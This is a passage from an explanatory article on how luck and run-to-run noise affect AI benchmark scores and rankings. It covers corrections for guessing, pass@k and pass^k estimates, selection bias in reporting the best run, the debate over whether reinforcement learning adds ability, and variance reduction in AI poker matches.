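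The estimate also depends on the number of attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. The researchers measure differences between questions by the variance of the questions' average results. With only two attempts, luck affects these averages a lot, and the calculation counts that variation as differences in difficulty.

A test's intraclass correlation depends on the model taking it, just as a game's depends on who plays it. On the same 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models.

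### How large the swings are

Bjarnason and colleagues produced the largest set of repeated runs on a standard programming test. They paired each of three models with each of two programs that let a model run commands, making six agents. They ran each agent on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

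These two sets of figures measure the same noise. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the gap grows with the number of draws. Twenty runs of the same agents would have produced wider spreads, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies.

The standard deviation between runs can also be used to estimate a rough intraclass correlation. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in one set-up. Multiplying the squared standard deviation by the number of tasks, 500, gives an average *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.11. This is half of the total variance of 0.23, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.5. Devstral-2, a stronger model, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points in another set-up, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.74. Both results are approximate because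 ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) includes an accidental placebo test. The system ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and only one of its four language-model components can change the ranking. Chen removed each of the other three in turn and reran the system on 624 patients at two settings. The share of patients with the correct diagnosis in first place should have stayed the same, but it changed by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Removing the component that writes the summary seemed to improve accuracy by 2.4 points, which a researcher who didn't know how the system worked could easily have reported as a discovery.

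Ratings can vary much more than percentages. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, entered five models in eight past contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and ran the contests three times. They gave each model an Elo rating by comparing its results with those of the human contestants. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third, on the same problems each time. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,832 should beat one rated 1,483 about 88% of the time.

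That difference of 349 points was the largest among the five models, while Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. A rating depends on rank among the contestants, so one extra solution can change a model's rating a lot when the model solves very few problems. DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a very hard contest on one run and none on another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points. The choice of contests affected the overall rating even more than the run did. The same model's rating was 2,070 in one division and 948 in another.

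How much scores vary also depends on how a model succeeds. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning methods for several scientific problems, with four runs on each of six of them. Gains from careful engineering were much the same in every run. On one problem, the gain depended on finding a non-obvious way to restate what the method should optimise, and the model found it in only two of the four runs.

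### When noise changes a ranking

Noise is more likely to change a ranking when the gap between the agents is small. Suppose two agents have true averages *g* points apart, and each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. If each agent is run once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the better agent scores higher with probability Φ(*g*/(σ√2)). The table uses the median σ of 1.5 points from Bjarnason and colleagues. Its last column gives their estimate of how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level.

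| True gap | Better agent ahead after one run each | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 68% | 36 |
| 2 points | 83% | 9 |
| 5 points | 99% | 2 |
| 10 points | over 99.9% | 1 |

These figures measure performance on the same 500 items, so they don't account for the possibility that another set would favour the other agent.

Potatmitis and colleagues found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one source. They ran each system 30 times. The best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its closest rival in 88%. The 77% is close to Heeb's poker result, where the better players were ahead after 240 hands in 76% of simulated contests. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck, just as playing more hands does. If the scores follow a bell curve, averaging five runs of each strategy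 would put the better one ahead about 95% of the time.

Most published rankings have both large and small gaps between scores, so noise tends to change the order in the middle but not at the ends. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making software run faster, eight agents completed three rounds, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. The agents in third and fourth sometimes swapped places, as did those in fifth to seventh, two of which had averages less than half a point apart.

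Noise in grading has much the same effect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports on four language models that each graded the same competitors repeatedly. Each grader picked the same winner every time, but with the main grader, two models in the middle of the table swapped places in four of ten repeats. Ma and colleagues report that no ranks changed when they reran the agents or the grader. However, they repeated only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, which had both scored 41.5% in the main results, so there was no established order to overturn.

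Rankings can be stable even on long tasks, where early mistakes can compound. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 models each ran a simulated business ten times. The researchers repeatedly split the ten runs at random into two sets of five and ranked the models on each set. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, and the same three models were the top three in 98.7% of the splits. This is good evidence that the ranking persists across runs, but every run used the same seed for the simulated market, so the ranking could change in a market with different customers and prices.

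Noise reversed the order of two models in the Codeforces ratings. MiniMax-M2 was 467 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.1 in the first run and 97 points behind in the third, while Kimi K2 beat them both every time. On the physics tasks, the standard deviation between runs averaged only 1.3 points, but the test's main suite has just 28 tasks, so *HEPToolBench 1.2* warns against ranking models that are only one or two passes apart.

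### Reporting the best run

All these calculations assume that nobody chose which run to report. If a developer runs a model several times and publishes the highest score, that score tends to be above the model's true mean. For scores that follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the published score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

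| Runs to choose from | Average excess in standard deviations | Average excess if σ is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 datasets used in conventional machine learning. The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Picking the best of 10 seeds inflated AUC by 0.016 on average, and picking the best of 100 inflated it by 0.026, or 1.63 times as much, the same ratio as in the table. The inflation was smaller for larger datasets and practically disappeared in those with 5,000 cases.

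A leaderboard can create this bias even if every developer submits one honest run. If twenty equally good models each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the one in first place will score about 2.8 points above its true average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after companies that won auctions for oil leases because they had overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a difference chosen in advance is larger than the noise, which an ordinary significance test does, from measuring how much the model in a given position gained from noise. The ordinary test doesn't measure that gain because ranking models by score already favours the lucky ones.

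Developers also select results when they try many prompts or settings on a test and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared such scores with reference values for 11 models and found the scores consistently too high. Adding a conventional confidence interval didn't help, because the interval is centred on the inflated score. The reliable remedy is to select on one set of results and measure performance on a new one, as Heeb did for poker winners.

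The clearest evidence of selection on a public leaderboard comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 rating points.

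Luck may not account for all of that 100-point gain. If the ten scores followed a bell curve, they would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce it, and some of that spread could come from real differences between the versions. A company that finds and releases its best version has improved its product, even if its published score is still somewhat too high. But the researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real site and found that this could give a systematic advantage even when the underlying models were identical, in which case the entire gain is luck.

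## Lucky guesses and success in one of many attempts

Averaging several runs does not remove the points a model gains by guessing. On four-option questions, random guessing still averages 25% however often the evaluator repeats the test. Guessing becomes a bigger problem when the evaluator counts an item as solved if any of many attempts succeeds, because each extra attempt is another chance to guess correctly.

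### Correcting a score for guessing

The classical correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random. Let *K* be the share of questions that the test-taker knows and *g* the chance that a guess is correct. The known questions add *K* to the score, and the remaining 1 − *K* add a fraction *g* of their number:

observed score = *K* + (1 − *K*) × *g*.

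Solving for *K* gives

*K* = (observed score − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

With four options, *g* is 0.25. An observed score of 70% then means the test-taker knows 0.45/0.75, or 60%, of the answers. Out of 100 questions, that is 60 known answers and 10 lucky guesses among the other 40.

When *g* is 0.5, the observed score is 0.5 + 0.5*K*, which is Heeb's poker formula with *K* in place of *S*. A contest decided by chance is like a true-or-false question the test-taker has to guess.

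The correction is right only on average. A test-taker who guesses on 40 questions typically gets 10 right, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Dividing by 0.75 raises the standard deviation to 3.7 points in the corrected score, so the correction removes the average benefit of guessing but increases the variation due to luck.

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because the number of options varies. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer to a question with *n* options scores −1/(*n* − 1). With four options, a wrong answer loses one third of a point. A blind guesser gets three answers wrong for every one right on average, so its expected score is zero.

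Some school exams use the same penalty, called negative marking, and give zero for a blank answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 models and allowed them to abstain. The models ranked in nearly the same order as they did by plain accuracy. GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. Abstaining is usually a mistake under these rules. A model that is 40% sure of an answer can expect 0.4 − 0.6/3, or 0.2 points, from giving it. Negative marking therefore also measures how well a model judges when to answer.

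### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the three-parameter version, a test-taker of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

*P*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the success rate of extremely weak test-takers. The equation has the same form as the correction for guessing, but with a probability that rises smoothly with ability in place of the fixed share *K*.

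Statisticians can estimate *c* for each question instead of assuming that it is one divided by the number of options. On a four-option question, *c* may be above 0.25 if one option is absurd, or below 0.25 if a wrong option attracts people who don't know the answer. The estimate needs results from many weak test-takers, because strong ones rarely have to guess.

The guessing parameter, *c*, makes a correct answer less informative. Suppose *a* is 1, and compare a model three units of ability above a question's difficulty with one three units below it. Without guessing, they succeed 95% and 5% of the time, so a correct answer is 20 times as likely to come from the stronger model. If *c* is 0.25, the success rates are 96% and 29%, and the ratio falls to about 3.4. A model that fails many easy questions therefore gets little credit for a correct answer to a hard one.

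Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, went further and modelled which wrong option a model picks. They used 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, and allowed for habits such as preferring a certain position in the list. Their method predicted unseen results more accurately than methods that use only whether each answer was right. If models guessed uniformly at random, their choice of wrong option would not help predict results, so the improvement is good evidence that their guesses follow patterns.

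### Partial knowledge and guesses that repeat

Suppose a model can reliably answer 40 of 100 four-option questions, can rule out two options on another 30 and guesses at random on the last 30. It will average 40 + 15 + 7.5, or 62.5 correct answers, and its score after the correction for guessing will be 50%. The extra ten points come from partial knowledge. The corrected score can also be too low. A model that can reliably answer 40 questions but picks a tempting wrong option on the other 60 scores 40%, which the correction reduces to 20%.

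*Check The Scoreboard* also tested partial knowledge directly, by asking models to list every wrong option. A model's score was the share of wrong options it listed, or zero if it listed the right answer. Switching to this test changed the ranking of models more than rewording the ordinary test's instructions did. It also revealed contradictions, where a model listed an option as wrong but picked it in the ordinary test. Within a family of models, larger versions and those that reasoned before answering contradicted themselves less often.

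Guesses are harder to detect when the model makes the same one on every run. A model that always picks option C when it doesn't know the answer has an item success probability of 100% on items where C is correct, the same as a model that knows the answer. Rerunning the test would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion, so the evaluator has to change the question.

In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 versions of each of 1,273 five-option questions from US medical licensing exams. They shuffled the options, replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", or offered the right answer alongside only one wrong option. Their strictest score counts a question only if the model gets every version right. GPT-4o lost about 14% of its correct answers under this rule. A smaller medical model, MedLlama3,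 had scored close to GPT-4o on the original test, but its score fell by more than half after the researchers adjusted it for inconsistency.

Blind guessing can't explain success on all 26 versions, because the chance of guessing every one correctly is less than one in a trillion. Failure on one version is much weaker evidence of guessing. A model that can answer a question but has an independent 0.6% chance of error on each version would still fail at least one of the 26 about 14% of the time. GPT-4o's drop could therefore come from occasional errors on questions it can answer. MedLlama3's much larger drop is harder to explain this way.

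Cavalin and colleagues did not reword the questions because doing so could introduce errors. They cite an experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the numbers in mathematics questions and found that models did significantly worse. Changing the numbers is a good way to check for memorised answers because the old answers are no longer correct.

### Answering without seeing the question

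Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. All 12 did better than chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. With four options, the correction for guessing would lower this to 41%, which would look like the share of answers the model knew, even though it had seen none of the questions.

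To find out how the models did it, the researchers read 180 explanations that three of the models had written before answering. Some of the methods were shallow. In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

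Other explanations involved relevant knowledge. The models ruled out false statements about animals, for example, or worked out what the missing question probably was. When a model tried to infer the ARC question and then answered correctly, its inferred question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. The researchers also could not rule out that a model had seen some of the questions in training.

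Their findings make it difficult to define a guess. A model that picks the odd item out isn't using chemistry, but its choice isn't random and would work again on a rerun. Reading the model's explanation helps separate such tricks from scientific knowledge, if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers checked this in several ways, such as by planting clues in the options to see whether the explanations mentioned them, but they still treat the explanations as soft evidence.

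### At least one success, or success every time

Let *p* be the item success probability. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probabilities of at least one success and of success every time are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

A blind guesser who picks randomly and independently among four options on each attempt has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), and about a one-in-a-million chance (0.25¹⁰) of being right all ten times (pass^10). A guesser who repeats the same choice on every attempt at a question averages 25% on both measures over many questions. A high pass@k on a multiple-choice test is therefore very weak evidence of knowledge, and pass^k screens out only guesses that vary between attempts.

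Evaluators have to estimate both quantities because they don't know *p*. Suppose they make *n* attempts and see *c* successes. Putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* gives biased estimates when *k* is greater than one. The standard method considers every possible group of *k* attempts out of the *n*. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of such groups. Of these, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures and C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes, so the estimates are

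pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With four successes in ten attempts and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts. Twenty contain only failures and four contain only successes, so pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. Using 0.4 in place of *p* would give 78% and 6%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut in effect draws the same attempt more than once, which is not the same as making a new attempt, so it overestimates pass^k on average.

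The formulas also require the attempts to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases in a single submission as *n*. A program that passes nine of its ten test cases is one failed attempt, and an evaluator who counts it as nine successes in ten attempts will greatly overstate the model's reliability.

An evaluator should calculate pass@k and pass^k for each item and then average them, because the average score alone doesn't determine either. The table compares a steady and an erratic model that both average 50%:

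| Measure | Solves half the items every time | Solves every item half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |

These two models are the extremes. For any average score *m*, pass@k lies between *m* and 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*, and pass^k lies between *m*^*k* and *m*. The difference between the two measures reflects the noise in repeated attempts. For two attempts, it is

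[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − *p*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is twice the variance of a single attempt at the item. Averaged over the items, this is twice what Wang calls prediction noise.

Real agents can be near either extreme. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran agents three times on 187 tasks on a simulated shopping website (*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, 2026). Li, Cai and colleagues report three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on planning problems such as vehicle routing, 34 of which they classed as hard (*ORAgentBench*, 2026). The last two columns of the table show what would happen if the agent had the same success probability on every task.

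| Agent and tasks | Average | At least one of three | All three | At least one, equal tasks | All three, equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 76.7% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard planning | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% | 35.8% | 0.3% |

On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.4-mini mostly solved the same tasks each time. On the hard planning tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 14 successes were spread over 11 tasks, and their distribution implies that it solved nine of those tasks only once in three attempts. The grader checked each plan against strict constraints and required good quality, so blind guessing is unlikely to explain the successes. The agent could solve these tasks, but a user who asked once would probably have received a failed plan.

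### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A high pass@k is central to a dispute about training models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful ways of answering more likely. This clearly raises the success rate on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also enables models to solve problems they could not solve before.

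Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original, or base, models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training makes existing solutions more frequent but reduces the number of problems the model can solve.

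Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so the average on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

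One objection is that the base models may have guessed more answers. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but over 1,024 guesses the chance of at least one correct answer is 64%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this stricter measure, training improved results at every number of attempts.

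Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The success rate on these problems was below 5%, so lucky guesses should matter most there. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model did so for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The arithmetic results are strong evidence that guessing does not explain most of the base model's rare successes, but the AIME sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

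The researchers also found that base models caught up on programming problems. A program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by guesswork, so luck is a less likely explanation for these results.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why standard training might not extend a model's range. If every attempt at a problem fails, as happens on the hardest problems, training has no success to reinforce. The paper argues that a better curriculum, or order of training problems, can overcome this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that current methods mainly preserve the base model's range of solutions, but notes that other researchers see larger gains in areas where the base model had little training.

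Multi-step tasks may be one such area. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a small model that could search a collection of documents. Each problem set had 100 problems, and the model attempted each one 64 times.

| Problems | Solved by base model | Solved after training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
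| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do when it has to gather information in sequence. The count in the last row is weak evidence for this. If each of the six changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The mathematics row also shows that a few problems can change in each direction even when training has no net effect. Combining the two search categories gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of some extension, but the gain was just as large when the searches were independent.

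Milletarì and Kundu made a similar comparison using Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 business tasks. Training raised the model's average success rate by about 9 percentage points. When only one of five attempts had to succeed, the trained version's advantage was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The trained version did better when every attempt had to succeed.

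Most of this evidence supports the view that standard training mainly makes existing successes more frequent, and the clearest exceptions are in tasks that use tools. Making successes more frequent is still a substantial gain in skill. Someone who gets a piano piece right once in 50 tries, then practises until they get it right half the time, has become a better pianist, even though they could sometimes play it correctly before.

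### A single proof checked by computer

A single success can show that a model is able to do something. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

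Luck can't plausibly explain a proof like this. If blind guessing succeeds with probability *g* on one attempt, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is at most *k* × *g*. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step and only one that works. These invented numbers are modest for a hard theorem, but they make *g* equal to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even after a trillion attempts, the probability of a lucky proof would be at most 10⁻⁸⁸. By contrast, someone who guesses blindly ten times on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once.

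The grader's accuracy matters as much as the difficulty of guessing. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, 100 failures will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. When an answer is hard to guess, the grader's error rate is effectively the chance baseline. A proof checker makes this rate extremely low, as long as the formal statement it checks means what mathematicians intended.

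A checked proof shows that the theorem is true and that the AI system could produce a proof, but not how often the system would succeed. One success in one attempt is consistent with any success probability above 5%, at the 95% confidence level. One success in 100 attempts gives a 95% interval for that probability of about 0.03% to 5.4%. Someone who hears about the success but not the number of attempts can't tell which estimate applies. A success on one chosen problem is even weaker evidence about other problems, because developers have little reason to publicise the ones on which their systems failed.

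Reliability matters little when an AI is trying to prove a theorem, because mathematicians need only one valid proof and can reuse it. It matters far more when an agent handles customers' refunds, because the agent must get each refund right and earlier successes don't make up for a mistake.

### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails every attempt, the estimates of both pass@k and pass^k are zero, and so is the standard error that evaluators would usually report. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the true success probability may still be above zero. Resampling the results also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains only failures.

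Evaluators can instead ask how large *p* could be without making the failures surprising. A model with success probability *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, uses this formula to report experiments that produced no successes. The resulting upper limit on the success rate is 22% for 12 trials and 9.5% for 30. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* for *n* trials.

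| Failed attempts, no successes | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An evaluator can also choose the limit first and then calculate how many attempts to make. The stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 consecutive failures to support the claim that *p* is below 1%, though no number of failures can prove that *p* is exactly zero.

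The limits in the table apply to one item. On a test with many items, the model is likely to have failed some of the unsolved ones through bad luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) corrects for this by replacing the 3 in the rule of three with the natural logarithm of *M*/0.05, where *M* is the number of items. For 100 items with 64 attempts each, as in the search experiment, the limit rises from about 5% to 12%. The base model may therefore have been able to solve a problem that it failed in all 64 attempts.

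Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. This makes it difficult to claim that a model can never do something. A useful claim about ability therefore has to state how many attempts are allowed, such as 128.

Reported results should also include the conditions of the test. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. An agent allowed only one search can find the director's name but can't then look up the nationality, and trying again doesn't help unless it already knows one of these facts. With two searches, it could succeed easily. A long run of failures is evidence of what the agent can do with those tools and limits, but it may be a poor guide to what the agent can do with better tools or looser limits.

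The number of attempts in a test also has to reflect the number in actual use. Suppose a company tests whether customers can trick its refund agent into paying them money they aren't owed, and all 100 attempts fail. If the true success rate is 0.1%, there was a 90% chance that all 100 would fail. But if 1,000 customers try the same trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

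## AI poker matches and other designs that cancel luck

An AI system can lose at poker because it plays badly, because it gets bad cards, or because a bluff that usually works happens to fail. Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck slowly: halving the standard error takes four times as many hands. Researchers also design matches so that much of the luck cancels out, and similar designs work for ordinary AI tests.

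### Playing the same cards from both sides

In a mirrored deal, two players play the same cards twice and swap seats in between. Suppose player A gets two aces and wins 40 chips from player B. In the replay, B gets the aces and wins 25 chips from A. Each player had the aces once, and A is 15 chips ahead.

Let *s* be A's average advantage per hand and *c* the value of holding the better cards. Then *s* + *c* = 40 in the first hand and *s* − *c* = −25 in the second, so *s* is 7.5 chips and *c* is 32.5. Someone who saw only the first hand would have estimated A's advantage at 40 chips, more than five times too high. Heeb used a looser version of this idea in the DiCristina case when he compared how different players did when dealt a king and a nine.

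Real mirrored hands cancel less luck than this. The players may bluff in one hand and not in the other, and the hands then play out differently even with the same cards.

A person who played both sides of a mirrored match would remember the cards, so organisers need two people for each match. For a 2017 match against its program Libratus, Carnegie Mellon University put four professionals into two pairs. Each professional received the cards that the program held against the other member of the pair, and one member of each pair played in a separate room. A language model can play both sides because it starts each match with no memory of the previous one.

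### Subtracting an estimate of the luck

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for action-informed value assessment tool, removes luck by calculation. It uses a value function to estimate how many chips a player can expect to win from any position. For each card dealt, it compares the estimate after that card with the average estimate over all the cards that could have come. It then subtracts the difference, which is the estimated luck, from the result.

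Suppose one card in four helps a player. The player wins 80 chips if a helpful card comes and loses 10 otherwise, for a true average of 12.5. The value function is slightly off and estimates +60 and −20. These estimates average 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 20 = 0, so the correction subtracts 60 chips after a helpful card and adds 20 after any other. The last row of the table uses much worse estimates of +100 and −20, which average 10.

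| Result | Helpful card (25%) | Other card (75%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 80 | −10 | 12.5 | 39.0 |
| Corrected, good estimates | 20 | 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Corrected, poor estimates | −10 | 20 | 12.5 | 13.0 |

The average stays at 12.5 in every row because the corrections always average zero. Each correction is the difference between an estimate and the weighted average of all the estimates, using the true probabilities of the cards as weights. A poor value function therefore removes less luck but does not bias the result.

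AIVAT applies the same correction to the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs 30% of the time in some position, whether it bluffs in a given hand is also luck. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program could have held after the same betting, since an opponent who can't see those cards would have acted the same way. In tests on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, correcting for the cards alone lowered the standard deviation of one hand's result from 26.0 chips to 21.3. The full method lowered it to 8.1, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

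The guarantee against bias holds only if the evaluator chooses the value function before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 published hands from a match between professionals and the program Pluribus. By adjusting the estimates afterwards, they could make any player appear to have won or lost by an overwhelmingly significant margin. When they adjusted the estimates to minimize the variance, all 14 players appeared to win, which is impossible because every chip one player wins is lost by another. Adjusting the estimates afterwards is the same mistake as reporting the best of several runs, but it is harder to spot because the hands are genuine.

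Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, proposes a related correction for human skat players. It gives more credit for winning with a weak hand, using winning chances estimated from expert games. Some websites even out results by dealing worse cards to stronger players, a practice Edelkamp says players regard as close to fraud.

### Matches against professionals

Researchers usually express a poker margin in big blinds, either per hand or per 100 hands. Professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a sizeable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). The first three matches in the table were two-player games, and Pluribus played six-player games.

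| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin per 100 hands | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico (2015) | 4 professionals | 80,000 | Lost by 9.1 | On the edge of significance |
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | Won by 49.2 | Over 4 standard errors; over 20 with AIVAT |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 specialists | 120,000 | Won by 14.7 | *p* = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | Won by 4.8 | Behind in chips, ahead with AIVAT |

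The *p*-value for Libratus is the probability of a margin at least this large if neither side had an advantage. It implies a standard error of about 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. If the noise per hand was the same in Claudico's shorter match, the standard error there was about 5, so Claudico's loss was 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. After seven days of play, it was still unsettled whether the four professionals were better than the program.

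Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, calculated the *p*-value as if the hands were independent. The hands were not entirely independent, because the professionals adapted during the 20 days and Libratus worked out responses each night to bet sizes they had used. But the result would stay statistically significant unless this dependence nearly doubled the standard error, and Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually.

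AIVAT changed DeepStack's estimated margin only from 49.2 to 48.6, but it cut the standard deviation by 85%, which made results against individual players informative. Of the 11 professionals who completed all 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat 10 by a statistically significant margin. Brown and Sandholm object that these opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. They had a rival program to promote, but their objection is fair, and AIVAT corrects only for luck, not for the choice of opponents.

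The Pluribus result depends most on the correction for luck. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reported that the program won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That must be the luck-adjusted figure, since Kim and Sandholm state that Pluribus lost chips overall. They defend the original result, though Sandholm helped build Pluribus. Accepting it requires trusting that the developers fixed the value function in advance. That trust matters far less for DeepStack, which was also well ahead in chips.

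### Poker between language models

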